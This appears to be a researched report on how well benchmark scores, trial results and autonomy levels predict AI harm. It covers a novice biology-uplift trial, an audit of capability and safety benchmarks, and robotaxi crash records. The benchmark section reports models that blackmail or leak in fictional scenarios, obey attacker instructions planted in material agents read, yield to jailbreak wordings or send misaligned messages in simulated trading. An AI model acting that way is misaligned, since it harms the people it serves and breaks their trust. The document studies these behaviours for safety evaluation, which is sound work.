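A better check on expert estimates is to give people AI and measure what they achieve. SaferAI considered using such studies as indicators but preferred benchmarks, because the studies are expensive and their results apply only to the models tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study so far in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025.

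The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, which matches SaferAI's assumption of full access. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

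Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance: completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
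| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row is compatible with AI reducing the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The p-values come from one-sided tests for an improvement, which give smaller values than the usual two-sided tests. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing that completions were rare. The model combines the evidence from all the tasks and gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps.

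The results were clearer for partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. AI users also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average.

Before the trial began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. About 21 of the 77 AI users would have succeeded at that rate, but only four did. The predicted ratio of 2.25 between the groups falls inside the trial's interval, so the forecasters may have been right about AI's relative effect while badly overestimating how many people would finish. SaferAI's loss estimates depend on both the relative effect and the number of people who succeed. The SaferAI team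 hopes to register predictions before similar trials in cybersecurity, which would show whether its experts make the same mistake.

### Why written tests pointed to a larger effect

Language models had looked much more useful before the trial. Hong and colleagues note that, by then, the leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Models also helped novices with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of such tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

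The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, just below the start of Zhang's. However, the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a ratio can't rise as far when the starting rate is high. In cell culture, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.81 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. The ratio could have risen much further on the central tasks, but almost nobody completed them.

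Part of the gap comes from how people use the models. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people weren't getting the best available answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in benchmarks. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Heavier use didn't clearly help. It was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73.

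The rest of the gap arises because people can know what to do and still fail to do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to carry out a technique. A written test does not measure this manual skill, so a high score can be a poor predictor of laboratory results even when it predicts written answers well.

The trial's result also depended on the choice of response. Counting only completed sequences showed no benefit from AI, while counting steps suggested a small and fairly consistent one. Steps are a more sensitive response, but they are less closely linked to harm, since an attacker who gets further and still fails may harm nobody. Even finishing the central tasks is only a stand-in for harm, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the skills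 as separate tasks, not as one continuous project.

The cell culture results also allow a rough calculation of efficiency for a binary outcome. Of the 153 participants, 95 succeeded. A forecaster who knew only this rate would have about 0.957 bits of uncertainty about each person's outcome. Also knowing whether the person had AI reduces this to 0.943 bits, a gain of 0.014 bits, or 1.5%. Nearly all of the variation between people had other causes. Having AI or not is a very crude measure of capability, but it covers the full range from no AI to the best models of mid-2025. The small gain in bits can still matter for expected harm, because it reflects a rise in the success rate from 55% to 69%.

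One of those causes may have been the participants' ability. In the internet group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.95 times the odds of success at cell culture. In the AI group the figure was almost the same, 1.84, though its interval just included no effect. If this pattern is real, a model's score is insufficient with respect to the user's skill, since an able user succeeds more often with the same model. A loss estimate would then need to include the mix of abilities among likely attackers, who may differ much from Boston undergraduates.

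The trial can't show how success rises with a model's score, because everyone in the AI group could choose among many models and switch between them, and OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through. Those models are also well over a year old, so the upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to current ones. To estimate this relationship, a future trial would need several groups, each restricted to one model, with the models' scores spread over a wide range. It would also need easier tasks or many more people, because four successes in a group of 77 are very little evidence about which model is better.

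## Capability and safety scores: an audit of models from 2024 and 2025

The biology trial couldn't link success to a model's score, because its participants switched freely between models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested each model separately. The study covered up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. Each model's scores came from a knowledge test, four safety tests and three other tests that served as outcomes. The researchers could then check how well the knowledge score predicts each outcome, and whether adding a safety score improves the prediction. Engineers similarly check whether adding magnitude improves a prediction based on the intensity value.

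The knowledge score averages results on two sets of exam questions: MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The safety benchmarks test different things:

- R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant an attacker's instructions in material that an agent reads while working, and check whether the agent obeys them.
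- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps, and measures how much of each task it completes.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for any conclusion. The three outcomes are success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, avoiding blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and jailbreak safety. A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's refusal. In the jailbreak test, each model received 50 forbidden requests in three such wordings. Higher scores are better or safer on every test.

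### Rank correlation and partial correlation

Benchmark scores have no common scale, so Wang and colleagues replace each score with the model's rank and correlate the ranks. If no models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. It is +1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Stretching or squashing a scale doesn't change the ranks, which helps with scores as arbitrary as these. But ranks also discard the size of the differences, so a rank correlation can't supply a damage function.

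Partial correlation asks whether two tests are still related among models with the same knowledge score. Wang and colleagues fit a line that predicts the outcome ranks from the knowledge ranks and keep the errors. They do the same for the ranks on a safety score, and then correlate the two sets of errors. In its simplest version, the result is

partial ρ = (ρ_so − ρ_sk · ρ_ok) / √((1 − ρ_sk²)(1 − ρ_ok²))

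where s is the safety score, o the outcome and k the knowledge score. Suppose that a safety score and an outcome each correlate 0.7 with knowledge, and 0.49 with each other. The 0.49 looks useful, but 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero. The safety score predicts the outcome only because both follow knowledge.

This closely resembles a sufficiency check. The knowledge score acts as the intensity measure, the outcome is the response, and the safety score takes the place of magnitude. If the knowledge score is sufficient, the partial correlation should be about zero.

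The usual engineering test, described by Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton in *Ground Motion Intensity Measures for Post-Earthquake Evaluation*, removes the intensity measure's influence from the response but not from magnitude. If the intensity measure and magnitude correlate at r, the estimated slope against magnitude is (1 − r²) times the true slope, or about half when r = 0.7. Partial correlation avoids this shrinkage because it removes the intensity measure's influence from both the response and magnitude. Neither method detects every kind of dependence, since a relationship that rises and then falls can give a correlation of zero.

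### One knowledge score and three outcomes

Wang and colleagues later added newer models and repeated two of the three outcome tests.

| Outcome | Correlation with knowledge, 2024–25 models | Correlation with knowledge, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

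The knowledge score is a fair predictor of task success, but not an efficient one. Its correlation with task success is 0.60, so the errors in the predicted ranks are still √(1 − 0.60²) = 80% as spread out as the ranks themselves. For avoiding blackmail or leaking, the errors are 90% as spread out as the ranks in the first set of models and 99% in the enlarged set, so the knowledge score is close to useless for predicting that behavior.

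The minus sign means that the more knowledgeable models in the first set tended to behave worse, but the 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so there may have been no relationship. There is firmer evidence that the score related quite differently to the two responses in the 20 models that took both tests. Its correlation with task success was 1.00 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48. Newer models didn't take the task test, so it is unknown whether the same holds for them.

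A modeller could therefore use a capability score to estimate how much an agent can get done for a criminal, but would need a separate measure of conduct to estimate how often it does harm without being asked. Even then, the outcomes here are stand-ins for real harm, since the blackmail is fictional and no test estimates losses. This is typical of the field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm.

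Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Safetywashing* that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Among the chat models of the time, those with greater general capability tended to score higher on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge (rank correlation 0.82), but lower on two tests of behaviour, which measured avoiding harm in text adventure games (−0.50) and not simply agreeing with the user (−0.67).

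R-Judge shows that the overlap can also depend on how testers summarise a single benchmark. The share of safe records that a model recognises as safe correlates with MMLU at only +0.16. Averaging that share with the share of unsafe records recognised as unsafe raises the correlation to +0.71.

The benchmark's official score, F1, has a worse problem. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, is right 52.7% of the time, and scores

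F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### What safety scores and developers add

Once Wang and colleagues adjust for knowledge, most of the safety scores add little that they can detect. The table gives the partial correlations. For R-Judge, these use the share of safe records recognised.

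| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail or leaking | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the +0.72 is clearly different from zero. It means that the knowledge score is insufficient for jailbreak safety, and that AgentHarm accounts for about half of the variation in jailbreak safety ranks that the knowledge score leaves unexplained (0.72² ≈ 0.52). This association is unsurprising, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues account for similarities between models from the same developer. The calculation excludes two models that had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the estimate would fall to 0.46 and the interval would include zero.

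Another weakness of AgentHarm as a measure of conduct is that it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.89, among the 18 models tested on all three of these benchmarks, but it has one of the lowest GPQA scores in the group. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence, which a more capable model from the same developer would not share.

Safety also varied by developer. Wang and colleagues took 33 models from seven developers, each with at least three models, adjusted the safety ranks for knowledge, and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. The effect size was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail or leaking and 0.57 for jailbreak safety, where 1 would mean that the developer explained all of the remaining variation.

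These figures allow for the number of groups, because sorting 33 models into seven groups at random would account for about 19% of the variation (6/32). The effect doesn't depend on any single developer. Leaving out each developer in turn gives values of 0.27 to 0.39 for the first outcome and 0.41 to 0.69 for the second.

OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar knowledge scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaking in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. A modeller who knew only the knowledge scores would have to give all three about the same estimate.

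The developer's name is probably a proxy for other things, such as training methods and release dates. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to carry on from a record of harmful actions. Release date was a better predictor than model size of whether a model avoided continuing those actions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided continuing them about 91% of the time, against 76% for the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Two models from one developer can therefore differ considerably, and a correction for each developer would need regular updating.

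Some of the developer effect may also be capability that the exams don't measure. MMLU and GPQA test what a model knows, not how well it plans or uses tools. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component that accounts for most of the differences between models, and a smaller one of borderline significance. The smaller component, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, seems to reflect being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. If developers do differ in this way, two models with equal exam results could have unequal skill as agents. Repeating the analysis with a capability score that includes agent tasks would show how much of the developer effect remains.

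### Small samples

Early in the project, Wang and colleagues had seven models with results on both R-Judge and AgentHarm. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, which suggested that models that judged safe records well were more likely to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Chance alone can easily produce the first result. If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of their rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models, so a correlation of at least 0.64 in either direction occurs about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Similarly, the correlation between MMLU and recognising safe records fell from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in twenty.

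Eighteen models are still few. The smallest correlation that a study can detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For 18 models this gives 0.62, the figure that Wang and colleagues report. For 40 models it is 0.43, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Most of the small partial correlations in the table above are therefore inconclusive. R-Judge's +0.37 for avoiding blackmail or leaking might be real and useful, or it might be noise. Wang and colleagues put their chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 at only about 35%.

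Other studies are also limited by small samples of models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) finds no correlation between capability and the rate of misaligned messages among twelve models trading in a simulated market. This agrees with the weak link in the enlarged set, but a sample of twelve is only enough to reliably detect a correlation above about 0.73. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests what models leave out of medical answers, includes one comparison of only five models, where a correlation had to exceed 0.90 to reach significance. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton cite a similar problem in engineering, where a study's conclusion about sufficiency changed with the number of ground motions.

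Dividing the models by developer makes the samples even smaller. Mistral's four models ranked in exactly the opposite order on avoiding blackmail or leaking as on knowledge, a correlation of −1.00, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The correlation was +0.59 for OpenAI's eight models and +0.71 for Anthropic's five. These figures are too uncertain to show that capability has opposite effects at different companies, but they are a reason not to assume the same slope for all of them.

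The shift in correlation from −0.44 in the first set to −0.16 in the enlarged set needs the same caution, because the estimated change of +0.27 has an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The correlation among the 19 new models alone was +0.07. Newer training might have removed the link between knowledge and bad behaviour, but the change is too uncertain to establish this. Wang and colleagues had predicted that the new correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44.

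Wang and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing the results of the one before. They ran each test only once per model. They tried only one of the four safety benchmarks, R-Judge, on newer models, and got usable results from five of those models. With those five included, R-Judge's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking fell from +0.37 to +0.23. The partial correlations in the table describe only the first set of models, which are now at least a year old.

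### How far a safety score depends on the test

Models that score well on one capability benchmark tend to score well on others. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation among 17 capability benchmarks is 0.73, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects. Wang and colleagues found no similar pattern for safety benchmarks. The correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. No single one of these benchmarks can therefore stand for safety in general, though this doesn't make any of them wrong, since they test different behaviours.

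Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reached a similar conclusion with twelve newer models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks' rankings of the models scored 0.10 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, where four random rankings would average 0.25.

Two features of the data weaken this finding. Ten of the twelve models had an attack rate of zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark is of little use for ranking them. On AgentDojo, every attack reportedly worked on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm, was the most resistant. A reversed AgentDojo scale would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because the results agree across AgentDojo's settings, but they would also agree if the scale were reversed.

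Different behaviours are only one reason why safety scores disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that test how models respond to harmful requests and take their categories from major AI providers' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI judge with its instructions and scale. They collected answers from 13 open models and had every scorer grade the answers to every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

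Changing the scorer moved the share of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat it as suggestive because their sample is small. In the most extreme case, the scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

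A scorer that is equally strict with every model causes little trouble, because a modeller can refit the damage function to its scores. Scorers cause more trouble when they change the order of the models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Users are most likely to need help choosing between models in the middle of the ranking.

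Wang and colleagues test whether a score predicts an outcome, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell test whether the score stays consistent when the instrument changes. A score could be consistent across instruments and still fail to predict the outcome. Predicting the outcome without that consistency is harder, because a ranking that changes with the judge can't predict a fixed outcome well under every judge. The jailbreak outcome in the audit also relies on an AI judge, but a second judge gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98.

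In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran more than 60,000 evaluations on six models and found that question format also affects measured safety. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed it by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would separate the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, but with only six models the interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the combined score is useless or very good.

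The choice of benchmark matters more for some harms than for others. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's data, different benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average for privacy was only 0.29. Their scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose people that stops short of giving instructions. Someone modelling fraud losses could probably use any of these benchmarks to rank models, but a ranking for privacy would depend largely on the benchmark chosen.

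## Autonomy level: driving automation and crash records

Most of the AI outcomes so far have been stand-ins for harm, such as simulated break-ins and fictional blackmail. Cars allow a test against real injuries, because engineers grade driving automation on a standard autonomy scale, and police, insurers and companies have recorded the crashes.

### What the SAE levels grade

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the scale's six levels in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ in who drives and who has to take over when something goes wrong.

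| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help with steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The feature steers and controls speed; the person watches the road | The person, at any moment, with or without warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The person, when the system asks |
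| 4 | High driving automation | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

Each level describes what the person is supposed to do, regardless of what they actually do. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* notes that a Level 2 feature doesn't become Level 3 when the driver looks away. The levels don't measure danger or skill, so a clumsy system and an excellent one are both Level 4 if neither needs a person to take over.

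Automatic emergency braking doesn't affect a car's level on the scale because it acts only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is still Level 0. But *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which such braking, combined with a collision warning, cut the risk of rear-end crashes by up to 50%.

### Level 4: Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the largest Level 4 record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. In Waymo's own comparison, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower than human drivers'.

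The rates imply about 182 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,023. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 182, the reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%.

The choice of comparison group affects the result more than chance does. For comparison, Waymo used police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raised the human crash figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without that step, the reduction would be about 74%.

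Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data covering 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, provides an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test over 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

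| Level | Who produced the figure | Cars and exposure | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Waymo | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Injury crashes | 82% fewer than human drivers |
| 4 | IIHS | Waymo, 50 million miles | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% fewer (60% to 75%) |
| 4 | IIHS | Waymo, 50 million miles | Injury crashes | 81% fewer (68% to 89%) |
| 4 | Swiss Re with Waymo | Waymo, 25 million miles | Bodily injury claims | 92% fewer |
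| 4 | Swiss Re with Waymo | Waymo, 25 million miles | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| 2 | Highway Loss Data Institute | BMW, 2013–17 models | Property damage claims | No gain beyond Level 1 |
| 2 | Highway Loss Data Institute | Nissan Rogue, 2018–19 models | Property damage claims | No gain beyond emergency braking |

Of these outcomes, insurance claims are the closest to what a loss model predicts, though the data cover how often people claimed and not the amounts. The reductions were nearly as large in the comparison with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Bodily injury claims were 90% less frequent and property damage claims 86% less frequent.

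Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, which makes Waymo's injury figures look better because those cars had nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. That figure also makes no adjustment for unreported crashes, so neither empty cars nor such an adjustment can account for most of the gap.

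Fifty million miles is too short a distance to show whether Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had about one over that distance. Waymo had none, but at the human rate that would happen by chance about a third of the time.

### Level 2: no detectable benefit

Cicchino tested whether partial automation prevents crashes that emergency braking and lane departure prevention do not. The study used 2013–2022 police records from 17 states and covered Nissan Rogues and BMWs with and without the feature. It counted only crashes that the feature could plausibly have prevented, on the freeways where drivers mostly use it.

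BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on freeways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or lower, where drivers would rarely have had the feature on. Something else about those cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

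The earlier claims data in the table have a similar problem. BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer property damage claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, had 25% fewer. But the second group also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds, so the larger reduction may not be due to the higher automation level.

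Cicchino didn't know whether the feature was on when a car crashed, and the cars are now at least seven years old. Newer hands-free systems could be better or worse. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords running one of these systems, BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. It concluded that drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The crashes show how a Level 2 system fails when the driver isn't watching the road as required, but two crashes are too few to establish a rate.

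### Harm does not rise with level

Taken at face value, these records show no change in crashes at Level 2 and a large fall at Level 4. A modeller who expected damage to rise with autonomy would have predicted the wrong direction.

Companies remove the driver only once the system drives well, and regulators require some proof, so the fall doesn't mean that removing the driver makes a car safer. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy cars commercially. Level 4 cars on the road have therefore been selected for driving skill, and removing the driver from a car that hasn't been, such as a 2018 Nissan Rogue, would result in a very different crash rate.

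Road type further confuses the comparison, because drivers use Level 2 features mainly on freeways, while the Waymo figures exclude freeways. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. If drivers used a feature only on interstates and it prevented no crashes, its crash rate per mile would still be 62% below the national average, since 0.10 / 0.26 ≈ 0.38.

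### How much rates vary within Level 4

An efficient measure would leave little scatter among systems at the same level. Waymo's own figures by city allow a partial test.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
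| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The logarithms of Waymo's five crash rates have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.56 for human drivers. Chance alone would produce about 0.24 for Waymo, because it had so few crashes in Austin and Atlanta.

The five rates don't show that Level 4 is an efficient measure, because they all come from one company's cars. That makes the record set too uniform, like the Van Nuys records, in which magnitude hardly varied. The test needs data from several companies at Level 4, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage.

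Crash rates in the human column differ more than threefold between cities, so Waymo's headline reduction depends on where it drives. If all its cars were in Los Angeles and crashed at the rate its cars there do now, the reduction would fall from 82% to 65%.

Even within one city, the estimated human crash rate depends on which streets are counted and whether unreported crashes are included. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo did adjust for them, and weighted its estimate towards the streets its taxis use.

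### Road, speed and weather at a fixed level

The clearest example that operating conditions matter at a fixed autonomy level comes from California. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard", while the same cars continued to operate as normal on city streets.

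*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere for the second time that year. The first pause followed similar incidents in May. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a recall of 4,000 cars. Waymo made changes and resumed the service starting in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

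The restriction shows that a regulator with access to the incidents judged the hazard acceptable on one kind of road and unacceptable on another, even though the automation level and the company were the same. It doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. It also doesn't show that Waymo's crash rate is higher on freeways, because the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries and Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

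Weather can have the same effect. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May 2026 because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas.

The evidence on speed is more numerical. In the reports that Teoh and colleagues read, from all Level 4 companies, the share of incidents serious enough for the police rose with the speed limit:

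- 18% at 25 mph or less (90 of 504)
- 29% at 30 to 40 mph (52 of 177)
- 44% above 45 mph (7 of 16)

Calculating these shares doesn't require mileage data, because each divides one count of incidents by another. They show that crashes on fast roads tend to be more severe, but not whether those roads have more crashes per mile. The last figure is based on only 16 incidents, but the first two are too far apart to be due to chance. Autonomy level is therefore insufficient with respect to speed when the response is severity.

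California's new rules let the state's DMV restrict a company by location, speed, weather and fleet size, all of which can vary within Level 4.

At Level 2, the system's design also matters because it affects the driver. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Some systems stay on when the driver steers, while others switch off. Owners of systems that stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are stated intentions, and the cars differ in other ways, but all the systems are Level 2.

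### Why incident counts by level mislead

Anyone can download US crash reports sorted by level, but the totals are not directly comparable across levels because the reporting rules differ. Under an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, companies must report a crash of an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) if it caused certain property damage or any injury that meets the order's criteria. They must report a Level 2 crash only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

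In the IIHS data, 537 of 736 Level 4 incidents involved no injury and were too minor for a police report, which also rules out an airbag deployment. At most 83 of those 537 struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. So at least 454 of the 736, or 62%, would not have met the current Level 2 reporting requirement.

Carmakers also miss some Level 2 crashes, whereas a robotaxi company knows when one of its own cars has been damaged. NHTSA points out that Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners and vary in how much data they transmit, so a carmaker may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

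Raw totals contain duplicates as well. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records for Level 4. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and 736 remained after they excluded those that occurred on private land, occurred under manual control, were not crashes or lacked a description. Of these, 159 were serious enough for a police report, and 105 of the 159 involved vehicles with no driver. The raw count is thus about eleven times the number of crashes that can fairly be compared with police-reported crashes of human drivers.

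The worst gap in the data is mileage, because a crash count equals the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that it had not adjusted the counts for fleet size or miles driven, because manufacturers hold that information and don't report it.

In 2023 Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 38 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Waymo had 16. Waymo drove 9.1 million miles, so its rate was 1.75 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues had no comparable mileage for Cruise and so calculated no rate. Cruise's rate would have been about the same as Waymo's if it had driven 22 million miles, but more than four times as high if it had driven 5 million. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.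 The operator may therefore matter a great deal at Level 4, but the public record can't show how much.

California's new rules require companies to report mileage. IIHS wants the same nationally, by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles kept apart.

### What autonomy level is good for

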